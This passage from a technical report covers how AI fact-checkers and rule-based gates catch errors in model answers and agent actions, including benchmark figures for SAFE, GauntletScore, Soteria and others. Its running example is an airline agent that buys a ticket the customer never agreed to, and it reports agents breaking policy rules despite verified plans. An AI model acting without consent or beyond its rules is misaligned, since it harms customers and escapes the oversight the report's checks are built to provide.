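| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

SAFE is slow because it runs up to five searches for every fact, and Zhao and colleagues found that many of them returned duplicates.

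Agreement can be high even when a checker misses most errors, provided that most of the facts are true. Wang and colleagues used balanced accuracy, and SAFE did much worse. They ran it on GPT-4o-mini alongside VeriScore, ElementCheck and FastFact, a checker from 2025 that relies heavily on what the model already knows. The accuracy and coverage figures are averages over three datasets, while the costs come from the largest of them:

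| Checker | Sentences covered | Balanced accuracy | Model calls per answer | Searches per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 96.4% | 53.5% | 125 | 94 |
| VeriScore | 73.5% | 64.5% | 45 | 34 |
| FastFact | 44.1% | 59.1% | 23 | 5 |
| ElementCheck | 80.9% | 64.8% | 26 | 21 |

SAFE's score of 53.5% is barely better than it would get by passing every sentence. Part of the shortfall may come from the scoring, because Wang and colleagues had to match each claim SAFE checked to a sentence and fail the sentence if any of its claims failed.

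ElementCheck, Wang and colleagues' own method, improves on VeriScore mostly in coverage and cost. On 2,468 sentences that VeriScore, FastFact and ElementCheck all covered, balanced accuracy was 74.4% for VeriScore and 73.8% for ElementCheck, a difference that could be due to chance. When the methods also had to distinguish contradicted sentences from inconclusive ones, ElementCheck scored 57.1% and VeriScore 51.8%.

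Replacing GPT-4o-mini with the newer GPT-5.1 made ElementCheck stricter but not much more accurate. On the largest dataset, it caught 79.8% of unsupported sentences, up from 56.1%, but passed only 67.0% of supported ones, down from 86.5%. Its balanced accuracy therefore rose by just two points.

The speed of checking matters if a customer is waiting. According to *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025), an average answer of 14 sentences contains 23 claims. VeriScore therefore needs 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches and 23 model calls to judge the evidence, which together take about 100 seconds. Rajendhran and colleagues trained a model with eight billion weights to extract and judge all the claims in one call, which made the whole process 6.6 times as fast.

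The faster checker's scores for whole answers correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80, but the two matched less well on individual claims. The faster checker gave the same verdict on 66% of VeriScore's claims, gave a different one on 18%, and left out 15%. Wang and colleagues compared it with human labels and found a balanced accuracy of 58.4%.

### False alarms when most claims are true

Take a longer answer, with 18 true claims and two false ones, and a checker with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. On average it flags:

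- 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 false claims
- 18 × 0.1 = 1.8 true claims

On average, 1.8 of the checker's 3.4 flags, or 53%, are wrong. If its errors are independent, it catches both false claims 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), only one of them 32% of the time and neither 4% of the time. The chance that it flags none of the 18 true claims is 15% (0.9¹⁸). It therefore flags both false claims and nothing else in about one in ten such answers.

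Withholding every answer with a flagged claim would be even less practical, because a completely correct answer with 20 claims would have an 88% chance of at least one false alarm.

A checker's errors often aren't independent. If two false claims rest on the same misleading page, the checker will probably catch both or miss both. A checker that catches 80% of false claims would miss both 20% of the time if its errors were perfectly correlated, compared with 4% if they were independent.

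The largest dataset in LLM-AggreFact, RAGTruth, has a similar imbalance, with 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones. GauntletScore, Hobbs and Hinson's checker, catches 90.8% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 15.1% of the supported ones. That is about 1,150 correct flags and 2,280 wrong ones, so about two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

One of the cheaper judges that GauntletScore uses catches only 78.9% of the unsupported claims on its own, but it wrongly flags only 7.3% of the supported ones. This gives about 1,000 correct flags and 1,100 wrong ones. GauntletScore has the higher balanced accuracy, 87.8% against 85.8%, because that measure gives both kinds of claim equal weight however rare one of them is. Compared with the single judge on this dataset, GauntletScore raises about eight additional false alarms for each additional error it catches.

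Real checkers tend to share errors, so requiring two to agree prevents fewer false alarms than it would if they were independent. Two independent checkers, each with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, would both flag a false claim 64% of the time and a true one only 1% of the time. GauntletScore accepts a contradiction only if two of its judges agree. On the 2,992-claim sample, it passed just 2.7 percentage points more supported claims than its strictest judge alone, and caught 2.0 points fewer unsupported ones.

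### Checkers that companies sell

GauntletScore is a product sold by Genstrata, whose founders include Hobbs and Hinson. It breaks a claim into parts and asks models from different providers closed questions about each part. A fixed formula starts at even odds and adjusts them with each answer, limiting how far any one answer can move the result. If the two cheaper models don't both find the claim supported with high confidence, a slower and more expensive model also examines it, which happened for about four claims in five. The product stores every answer, so a reviewer can trace a verdict to the passages behind it.

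Hobbs and Hinson report that GauntletScore, a commercial fact-checker, reached a balanced accuracy of 79.5% on LLM-AggreFact, level with the best published result. They ran the test themselves, after freezing the software and committing to a stopping plan. Outsiders can recompute the score from the published predictions and public labels, but they can't rerun GauntletScore because its code, prompts and choice of models are secret. The score also covers only part of the product, which normally searches the web and public records and weighs sources against one another. Hobbs and Hinson switched off those features for the test.

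*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a checking layer from FlowX that compares values in a model's output with the source and checks the arithmetic between them. The public test uses a minimal reimplementation without the commercial version's language-model judge, so it does not show whether the product achieves the zero hallucination in the title.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of vendors' documentation, lists a search tool in Google's Vertex AI platform that returns results with source links and attributed snippets. Links help a reader check a statement but don't establish whether it is true. When Min and colleagues examined PerplexityAI in 2023, they found citations on 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

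Vectara uses its own detector, HHEM, to rank other companies' models by how often their summaries contain unsupported statements (*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, 2025). Hobbs and Hinson cite Vectara's October 2026 table, in which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. These rates include the detector's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 5% of faithful summaries, a model that made no errors would still be given a rate of 5%.

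## What retrieval-based checking misses

Even a careful judge will go wrong if the search returns the wrong document, such as last year's fare table or a rule without its exception. The search may also find nothing. Better retrieval can prevent some of these failures, but it can't answer a question that no document settles, such as whether a customer agreed to a purchase.

Most of the relevant tests involve tools that search before they write an answer, whereas a checker searches afterwards. Both can fail to find the right document, or misread it.

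### Missing and outdated documents

US courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that don't exist, and a checker could catch such citations before anyone files them. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested several such checkers. They took 1,000 excerpts from old legal briefs and planted errors in half of them, such as invented cases, wrong page numbers or misstated rulings. They added 300 model-written descriptions of rulings, most of them inaccurate, and ran the checkers on 390 of these texts.

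Without search tools, GPT-5 caught 58.2% of the errors. With access to the web and to CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, it caught 84.4%, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Claude Code, an agent that ran on Opus 4.8 in this test, caught 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were correct.

Some of the false alarms came from gaps in the CourtListener database, which lacked 132 of the correct citations in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as fabricated, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 confirmed another 40 from other sources and left 33 undecided.

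Real errors can also go undetected when a checker can't retrieve the source it needs. GPT-5 caught only 52.8% of wrong page references, and Liu and colleagues point out that the page numbers for many cases are available only in subscription databases.

An outdated document can do more damage than a missing one, because the search appears to succeed. If an airline raised its bag fee from $50 to $65 but left the old price list online, a checker could find the old list and approve an answer that says $50.

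*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, tested how AI assistants handle news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was seriously flawed in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including outdated information. Copilot, for example, gave results for Portugal's parliamentary elections that ignored the vote of May 2025.

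The 20% figure better reflects how often the assistants got facts wrong, since an answer could count toward the 45% just for lacking proper attribution. Gemini also raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

The EBU and BBC report some improvement since a BBC test from February 2025, but they caution against comparing the two directly. The closest to a repeat is a Polish study from January 2026, which had similar results, according to Markowska (2026) in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*.

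For the 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers at the British charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots still sometimes presented old information as current. Several also gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

In a separate test, Full Fact (2026) asked language models about false claims that were circulating online. Several models gave misinformation both before and after the charity had published articles correcting the claims. The test doesn't show whether these models failed to find the corrections or found them and didn't use them.

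### Real sources that don't support the claim

A citation can point to a real document and still mislead. In 2023 and 2024, companies claimed that their legal research tools, which searched case law before answering, avoided or eliminated hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these tools between March and May 2024 (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024). They preregistered 202 questions, entered them by hand and graded every answer themselves. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was factually wrong or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source for its main claims.

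| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Magesh and colleagues then compared the hallucinated answers with the documents that each tool had retrieved, to find likely causes. An answer could have more than one:

| Share of hallucinated answers with this cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
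|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The tool made an error of reasoning or fact | 28% | 61% | 49% |

The Lexis tool's errors came mostly from its sources, while the Westlaw tool often retrieved relevant text and misread it. Reasoning errors affected about one in five Westlaw answers, compared with one in twenty for Lexis. In one answer, the Westlaw tool wrote that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the game Second Life, but the passage it cited described an announcement by the defendant. More documents wouldn't have prevented that error, because the tool had already retrieved the right one.

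A checker can easily miss an exception if it retrieves only part of a source. Ask Practical Law AI answered that the law can bar people under domestic-violence restraining orders from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, a group of southern US states. The article it cited mentioned a federal ban but added that the Fifth Circuit's appeals court had found the ban unconstitutional. A checker that retrieved only the sentence about the ban would have passed the answer. The answer was wrong in spring 2024 but became right that June, when the US Supreme Court upheld the ban. A checker using the old article would now reject it.

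Conflicting documents are a related problem. Lexis+ AI presented the rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, as current law and cited the decision that had overruled it. Both decisions discuss the rule, so a search for similar text could return either one. To choose between them, a checker must know which court has the final word and which decision came later. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that tests should examine whether a source supports a claim in the relevant place and on the relevant date, and whether the answer left out a source that matters.

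Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, objected to an early version of the study, saying in a statement in LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) that Practical Law wasn't meant for this kind of research and that Westlaw's tool was the right one. That fairly explains Practical Law's many incomplete answers. But Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, and when it finally granted access, the tool hallucinated about twice as often as the other two. This may be partly because its answers were longer, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

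Magesh and colleagues made the questions difficult on purpose, so their rates don't estimate how often lawyers encounter these errors in everyday work. The products have also changed since 2024.

The closest later test is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which put 200 questions from law firms to four products in July 2025. Three specialist legal tools answered 78% to 81% of the questions accurately, and ChatGPT answered 80% accurately. These scores are higher than any in the 2024 study, but they don't establish that the tools improved, because neither Lexis nor Westlaw took part and the questions represented everyday legal work. The prompts also named the jurisdiction to search, which made it easier to avoid sources from the wrong one. On 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores were 14 points lower on average.

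False citations still reach the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The increase may reflect wider use of AI and closer scrutiny by judges as well as any change in error rates.

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured whether the sources a model cites support what it writes. They tested seven models on 800 medical questions and checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of responses were not fully supported.

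Those two figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster. If they occurred at random, a response with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), but just over half of the responses were fully supported. One unsupported statement is therefore a reason to examine the rest of the response more closely. The statement may still be medically correct, though, and supported by a source that the model didn't cite.

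Searching the web before answering did solve the simpler problem of invented links. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes an earlier round of the same research, in which four of five models invented many of their links and only the one that searched first did not.

These models are now several generations old, and newer ones may cite better. But other models, outside medicine, have also given citations that don't support their claims. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that journalism professor Jean-Hugues Roy asked seven chatbots for the day's news in Québec throughout September 2025. They gave him 839 links. Only 311 led to an article, and only 142 (17% of all the links) led to one that matched the chatbot's summary.

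### When the judge's memory conflicts with the text

The judge in a fact-checker is usually also a language model, which has learned facts from its training. If the airline builds the assistant and the checker on the same model, both may have learned the old $50 fee for an extra bag. The checker may then accept the assistant's claim that the fee is $50, even when the retrieved text gives the new fee of $65.

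A retrieved passage can contradict what a model remembers. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this conflict from contradictions among retrieved passages and from contradictions within the model's own memory. Experiments on how models respond to it have reached apparently opposite results. When Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer in a passage with a different name, models kept to the answer they remembered in 47% of cases. When Xie and colleagues (2024) gave models fluent passages that argued for a different answer, the models followed the text 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence.

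Neither figure measures success, because a model should keep to its memory when the passage is wrong, and a model that follows every passage is only as reliable as the search. The experiments do show that a well-written page can persuade a model even when the page is false.

A newer model was also easy to mislead. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues (2025), which *Three Regimes* also discusses, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on questions that relied on its own knowledge. When it also received plausible text that conflicted with that knowledge, its score fell to 33.7%. The experiments use different tasks, so they can't show whether models have become better or worse at resolving such conflicts.

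Facts that change over time seem to be the hardest to correct. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a fact's tendency to change was the strongest and most consistent sign that retrieved text would not alter a model's answer. This limits the value of retrieval, because such facts are the main reason to search.

Changing the model's internals may not be a simple fix. Researchers have found that some attention heads, small components that move information between parts of a text, favour the model's memory, while others favour the retrieved passage. *Memory vs. Context?* describes later work in which these heads switched roles when the degree of conflict between memory and passage changed slightly.

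A judge from a different provider may not share the assistant's mistaken memory, though models trained on similar web pages can learn the same outdated fee. The airline can change the fee in a copy of its fare rules and run the check again. If the verdict stays the same, the judge isn't relying on the document.

### What better retrieval can fix

Retrieval does reduce errors that come from missing or outdated knowledge. Magesh and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on their questions without a search tool, and it hallucinated more often than any of the three legal products. GPT-5's rate of catching citation errors also rose from 58.2% to 84.4% when it had access to search.

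The benefit of retrieval-based checking may depend on how much the model already knows. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that checks each claim in a medical answer against guidelines and corrects errors. Smaller models gained the most. Larger models improved about as much when they were simply asked to refine their own answers. These results are consistent with the smaller models lacking more of the facts, but those models also had more room to improve.

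The choice of sources also matters, and it can involve a trade-off between quality and recency. In Vals AI's test, the specialist legal tools scored six points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of their sources. ChatGPT did better only on questions that required the most recent information, probably because it searched the open web while the legal tools often relied on their own databases.

Some checks fail because the checker can't access the source. Liu and colleagues contrast the US with Canada, where a free database, CanLII, has nearly every court decision since 2001. If the US had an equivalent, fewer checkers would mistake a real case for an invented one, even if the models didn't improve.

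The airline is in a better position than a lawyer or a journalist because it writes the documents itself. It can delete old fare tables, put an effective date on each rule and keep exceptions next to the rules they modify. If the judge is sound and the assistant accepts corrections, the airline could remove most errors about fares and fees. But it couldn't tell from those documents whether the woman in the Denver example wanted the ticket.

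### True sentences and a wrong booking

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, which discusses health information, separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation and intended action. Even a source that meets all three conditions may not settle whether the action was right.

In the Denver booking, imagine that the agent sends the customer a fuller message after buying the ticket: "You have a seat on the 3:40 flight on Friday. It cost $212, the lowest fare that afternoon. Basic economy tickets can't be changed." A checker with access to the airline's records would return these verdicts:

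| Claim | Reference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has a seat on Friday's 3:40 flight | Booking record | Supported |
| $212 was the lowest fare that afternoon | Fare list | Supported |
| Basic economy tickets can't be changed | Fare rules | Supported |

The message would get a FActScore of 100% even though the customer has a ticket she never agreed to buy. Even if the checker retrieved the rule that requires her confirmation, it would find no contradiction, because the message contains no claim about confirmation.

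No improvement in the search can fix this. Imagine a second customer who did agree, bought the same ticket and received the same message. The claims are identical, and so are the fare rules and the booking details. A checker that considers only those things has no basis for treating the two bookings differently. If this holds for every pair of bookings, then:

share of bookings without a yes that it flags = share of bookings with a yes that it flags

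The check's recall for missing consent equals its false-positive rate. For example, a checker that flags 10% of 40 bookings made without consent will also flag 10% of 60 bookings made with it. That gives four correct flags and six false alarms, the same proportions expected from choosing ten bookings at random. The evidence would be just as uninformative with a better model or a larger collection of documents.

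The argument would be weaker if agents wrote differently when they had consent, for example by adding "as you agreed". But an agent that mistook "looking for the cheapest seat" for consent might add those words too.

The same limit applies when an agent reports that it has saved a receipt to the customer's account. A help page can explain how saving works, but it can't show that this receipt was saved, because the page predates the receipt. The airline has to look in the account. A search also can't establish whether a lawyer read a case before citing it. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions a federal court that, in October 2026, reviewed filings whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Even if every proposition had been correct, the lawyer would still have failed to confirm them.

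A checker that splits a message into claims will also miss omissions, because they leave it no claim to check. Perhaps the same flight had a standard ticket for $225 that allowed changes, and the agent's message didn't mention it. The fare list includes that ticket, but it doesn't contradict the statement that $212 was the lowest fare. To catch the omission, the airline would need a list of what a customer must be told before buying, and a check that looks for each item. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes a similar weakness in news chatbots, which can get the facts right while failing on context and judgement.

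The hardest case is a fact that the agent states and then ignores. If the customer had written that her Friday meeting might move, a ticket she couldn't change would have been a poor choice. The agent's sentence about basic economy tickets would still pass the check, even though the agent ignored the restriction when choosing the ticket.

In the stock-ordering simulation STOCKTAKE, a fact-checker could have confirmed the models' correct diagnoses without detecting the bad orders that followed. Determining whether a fact influenced a decision requires an experiment, such as replaying the decision with the fact changed.

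To establish that the customer agreed to this purchase before the agent made it, the check needs the whole conversation in order and the time of the booking call, which a few retrieved passages can't provide. The airline could add the conversation to the collection and search it for consent, but that would supply only some of the missing evidence. A search for "the customer agreed to buy" could return her remark about the cheapest seat, and a lenient judge might accept it. Even a real "yes" might be her answer to whether she wanted an aisle seat.

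## Checking actions with fixed rules and readings of the system's state

The airline could make consent much easier to check by adding a confirmation page. When a customer clicks "buy", the page would save the flight, the price, the fare class and the time. The booking tool could then refuse any purchase without a matching earlier confirmation. Ordinary software can apply this rule, and it always gives the same result for the same records. It would block the Denver booking whether the agent had forgotten the policy, misread the customer or known that she hadn't agreed.

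He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, write rules for agents as logical formulas. In their notation, the airline's rule could look like this:

∀ b: Book. ∃ k: Confirm. k ≺ b ∧ k.flight = b.flight ∧ k.price = b.price

In words, for every booking b there must be a confirmation k that came earlier and has the same flight and price.

Software can apply such rules to a whole plan before the agent starts, to each step before it runs, or to the result afterwards. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies, of which 15 checked plans in advance, eight checked steps as the agent took them and six checked the record afterwards. Checking a plan can prevent irreversible mistakes, but the agent has to commit to a complete plan. Checking each step suits agents that decide as they go, but it can't cover steps they haven't chosen yet. Checking the result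 can't prevent the action, but it can stop the agent from making things worse.

### The whole plan

*Guardian Angels in the Wild* applies plan checks to agents that command physical devices, including insulin delivery systems. The model writes out its complete plan, and a simulator tests whether the plan is safe and feasible before any device receives a command. If the plan is unsafe, the model gets a limited number of attempts to repair it. If those attempts fail, the system falls back on a safe alternative.

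He et al. check plans by proof instead of simulation. In one of their examples, a customer wants to cancel a reservation. The policy allows this only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours and hasn't flown any part of the trip. The model's plan looks up the reservation, calculates the time since booking and cancels if it is 24 hours or less. Each step is reasonable, but the plan never checks whether the customer has flown any part of the trip.

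Their system, Soteria, finds the omission by following every path through the plan and tracking what the software will have established at each point. On the path that ends in a cancellation, the software will have established the age of the booking but not whether the customer has flown. A program that proves logical statements therefore can't prove that the plan follows the policy, so Soteria rejects the plan and gives the model a description of the problem. The model can try again up to eight times. Soteria also checks that every tool would receive valid inputs and that the plan can't get stuck halfway.

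Checking a plan can also cover steps required after an action. In one set of tasks, agents had to read each file back after writing it. A plan check can confirm that every path through the plan includes this read, which can't be determined by inspecting the write alone.

During the task, Soteria also checks each tool call against the rules and blocks any that would break one. He and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time on 50 airline tasks from τ²-Bench. Success here means completing the task without breaking a rule:

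| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Verified plan | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Verified plan built from reusable parts | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| The same, with a check before each call | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verifying the plans prevented few violations. The reusable parts made correct plans much easier to write, and 65 of 68 plans passed verification with them, compared with 38 of 60 without. But GPT-5.4-mini still broke the rules 12 times, and most of those violations probably occurred because the agent departed from a correct plan in its context. This resembles the failure to use the confirmation rule in the Denver example, and a gate was again the remedy that worked.

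The zero violation counts are less impressive than they look, because He and colleagues counted violations with the same rules that the gate enforces. They also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results. The rules cover only tool calls, their inputs and their results. A customer's "yes" is a message, so unless a tool records it, an agent could buy a ticket without asking and no violation would be counted.

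The success rates are better evidence that the system helps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks with Soteria and 56% with the best alternative.

### Each step before it runs

An error message gives the agent a chance to try again, but a silent failure doesn't. For example, an agent may ask an editing tool to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file that has gained a line since the agent read it. The tool overwrites the wrong lines and reports success.

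In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested whether simple software could catch such mistakes before they took effect. One test used shell commands, the typed instructions that make a computer run programs. It included 1,986 valid commands from a collection of examples that people had written for other users. Althoubi then altered commands to produce 1,986 examples of each of four errors: a program that doesn't exist, malformed syntax, an invented long option (such as "--colour" for a program without that setting) and an invented short option. In total, the test had 9,930 commands for 482 programs.

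The verifier has the shell parse each command without running it, looks up the program's name, and compares the command's options with those in the program's help pages. If it can't extract any options from the help pages, it lets the command's options pass.

| Checks | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Program name | 25.5% | 0% |
| Program name and syntax | 50.0% | 0% |
| Program name, syntax and options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
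| The same, but abstaining on ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The labels for the invalid commands were only partly independent of the verifier, though Althoubi assigned all the labels before running it and describes them as independent. Althoubi confirmed bad syntax with the verifier's own parser and missing programs with its own lookup, which guaranteed perfect recall on those two kinds of error. Recall for invented options was 91.6%, which mostly reflects the share of programs with readable help pages (91.1%). The false-positive rate is more informative because people wrote the valid commands for a different purpose. All 198 false alarms involved real options that the software had failed to find in the help pages.

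Four-fifths of the commands in the test were invalid, and real agents probably make far fewer of these errors. All 42 commands in a small sample from a Claude model were valid. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 commands are invalid, with the same mix of errors as in the test. The full verifier would catch about 19 of them but also flag 98 valid commands. The checks on names and syntax alone would catch ten and flag no valid commands. Althoubi therefore recommends blocking commands that fail those two checks but only warning the agent about suspicious options.

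The verifier abstains when several letters follow a single dash, as in "-rn", because they could be one option or two. Abstaining lowered false positives from 10.0% to 7.0%. It did not reduce recall, but none of the invented options had this form. If a real agent invented one that did, the verifier would not catch it.

The other test involved 640 edits to 224 Python files. Althoubi fixed the correct result of each edit in advance, expressed the edit in several formats, and then changed the file's indentation or shifted its lines. Formats that quote the old code were much safer than those that give a position:

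| How the edit identifies the place to change | Correct after the file changed | Wrong, with no error |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers, after a shift of one line | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact quotation of the old code | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Approximate match to a quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |

Using a name to identify which function to replace was also risky. Even in unchanged files, 12.7% of those edits replaced the wrong function because two functions had the same name.

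Approximate matching's rate of silent failure rose to 39.3% when one edit changed two places in a file. Althoubi's remedy is to refuse when unsure. The software accepts an approximate match only if its similarity score is at least 0.90 and beats the runner-up by 0.20. This reduced silent failures to one in 8,320 trials. But on changed files it applied only 51% of single edits, compared with 98% for ordinary approximate matching. After a refusal the agent has to try again, but that is better than corrupting a file without anyone noticing.

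The airline could apply the same lesson to its booking tool. If the tool accepts "option 3" from a list of search results, and the list changes before the agent books, the customer gets a different flight and nobody sees an error. If the tool requires the flight number, date and price, the software can compare them with the current fare and refuse the booking if they don't match.

These checks establish only that the software can carry out an action as written, and Althoubi acknowledges that they don't show it was the right action. The Denver booking would pass, because the flight existed, the fare was current and the card worked. To stop it, the airline needs a rule about what the agent is allowed to do.

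In *VerAct*, Nguyen tested such rules, including limits on medication and spending and requirements to complete one step before another. A language model proposes each action, and a program called a symbolic checker then uses logic and arithmetic to test whether the action follows the rules. In 28,080 episodes with four models, the agents succeeded 80.1% of the time and never broke a rule. An alternative that built its safeguards by generating code succeeded only 15.4% of the time.

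Having the models verify their own actions lowered performance by 41%. Nguyen attributes this mostly to confusion about time (62.9%) and arithmetic mistakes (33.5%). A program would do better at both. Suppose the airline's agent may spend up to $500 a day for a customer and has already bought tickets for $212 and $180 today. A program with access to the purchase records will refuse another ticket for $130, since the total would be $522. A model has to find the earlier purchases in a long conversation, work out which ones were made today and add them up.

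This result is a good reason to leave dates and sums to ordinary software. It provides much less evidence about rules that require interpretation, or about a separate model that checks the agent's work.

*VReAct* (2026) reports a similar advantage on a very small scale. Fixed checks made eight of the nine corrections observed in 47 runs, at no additional cost. The two versions without verification answered none of the ten questions, because every run reached a limit on steps or text before answering. The pilot is therefore better evidence that checks help an agent stop than that they make its answers more accurate.

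### The result afterwards

Sometimes a tool call succeeds but the response never arrives. A booking agent might see a timeout, try again and buy the customer a second seat. The agent doesn't know that the first purchase went through, so it hasn't ignored anything it knew. Checking the booking database can supply the missing information.

In August 2026, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested software that takes this look before it allows a retry. After an unclear response, the software checks a postcondition, a list of everything that must be true if the action worked. When the agent records an invoice in a table, for example, the postcondition is:

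C = (the row exists) ∧ (the invoice number matches) ∧ (the amount matches)

If the software only checked whether the row existed, it would accept a half-finished record with the wrong amount.

The check has three possible outcomes. If the postcondition is true, the software reports success and doesn't repeat the action. If it is false, the software can try again. If the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome is "unknown", and the software should wait and check again.

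The third outcome is necessary because many systems keep several copies of their data, and an update takes time to reach them all. If the software reads a copy that hasn't received the booking yet, the purchase appears to have failed. Treating this as "false" could cause the duplicate booking that the check was meant to prevent. The airline could instead treat a missing booking as "unknown" until the longest normal delay has passed.

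Mansoor and colleagues also add an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when the software repeats a request. A server that supports such keys can recognise the repeat and avoid carrying out the action twice. Without them, a badly timed retry can still create a duplicate.

They tested the approach in a simulator that injected timeouts, delayed updates, partial changes and conflicts. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, where 35% of calls timed out after the request had gone out, the results were:

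| Task and measure | Retrying without a check | Checking before a retry |
|---|---|---|
| Activating a customer: task success | 64% | 100% |
| Activating a customer: runs with a duplicate action | 72% | 20% |
| Recording an invoice: task success | 96% | 100% |
| Recording an invoice: runs with a duplicate action | 76% | 20% |

Duplicates fell sharply, but the 100% success rate for activating customers is hard to trust. The task called for exactly one message, yet a fifth of those runs repeated an action that should have happened once. The success measure evidently didn't count every duplicate as a failure.

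The comparison also favours the new method somewhat, because the other agent was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Each figure comes from only 25 runs with one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and the researchers wrote the postconditions by hand for two tasks.

A separate experiment suggests that checking matters more than retrying. Agents succeeded in about 58% of runs when they retried without checking, 72% when they checked and retried if necessary, and 80% when they checked but never retried. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. Still, each retry gives the system another opportunity to fail, so an airline might prefer to pass an uncertain purchase to its staff.

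A check on the result can also catch an action that went through as the agent intended but shouldn't have happened. If the airline compared each new booking with the saved confirmations, it would find the Denver ticket within seconds. But by then it would have charged the customer's card, and someone would have to reverse the sale.

### Rules that take the decision away from the model

A gate lets the model choose and then blocks bad choices, but in some cases a fixed rule can make the choice itself. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a maternal-health assistant for India that applies emergency rules before the language model writes anything. The software looks for words that show whether the message concerns a pregnancy, a mother after birth or a newborn, and then for explicit danger signs, such as severe bleeding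 or loss of consciousness. If it finds a danger sign, it sends a message that experts wrote in advance.

The stage matters because the same symptom can call for different responses. A severe headache with changes in vision counts as a crisis during pregnancy, but after birth it calls for same-day care. If a rule recognises the danger sign, the model cannot do what ChatGPT Health did in the asthma case, where it identified signs of respiratory failure but advised waiting.

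On 150 test questions, the assistant escalated 78 of 90 emergencies (86.7%) and nine of 60 other cases (15%). It escalated 95.6% of the cases that needed immediate care but only 77.8% of those that needed care the same day. These figures reflect the combined effect of the rules, software that matches indirect descriptions to known symptoms, and the language model's own decisions to escalate.

When Jha and colleagues ran the assistant on 781 questions from real users, it sent a prewritten message 17 times. Experts agreed with 15 of those decisions, including all four emergency referrals. In one of the two errors, the assistant refused to discuss a vague description of pain that might have been an emergency. The experts reviewed only those 17 cases in this exercise, so the results can't show how many emergencies the assistant missed among the other 764 questions.

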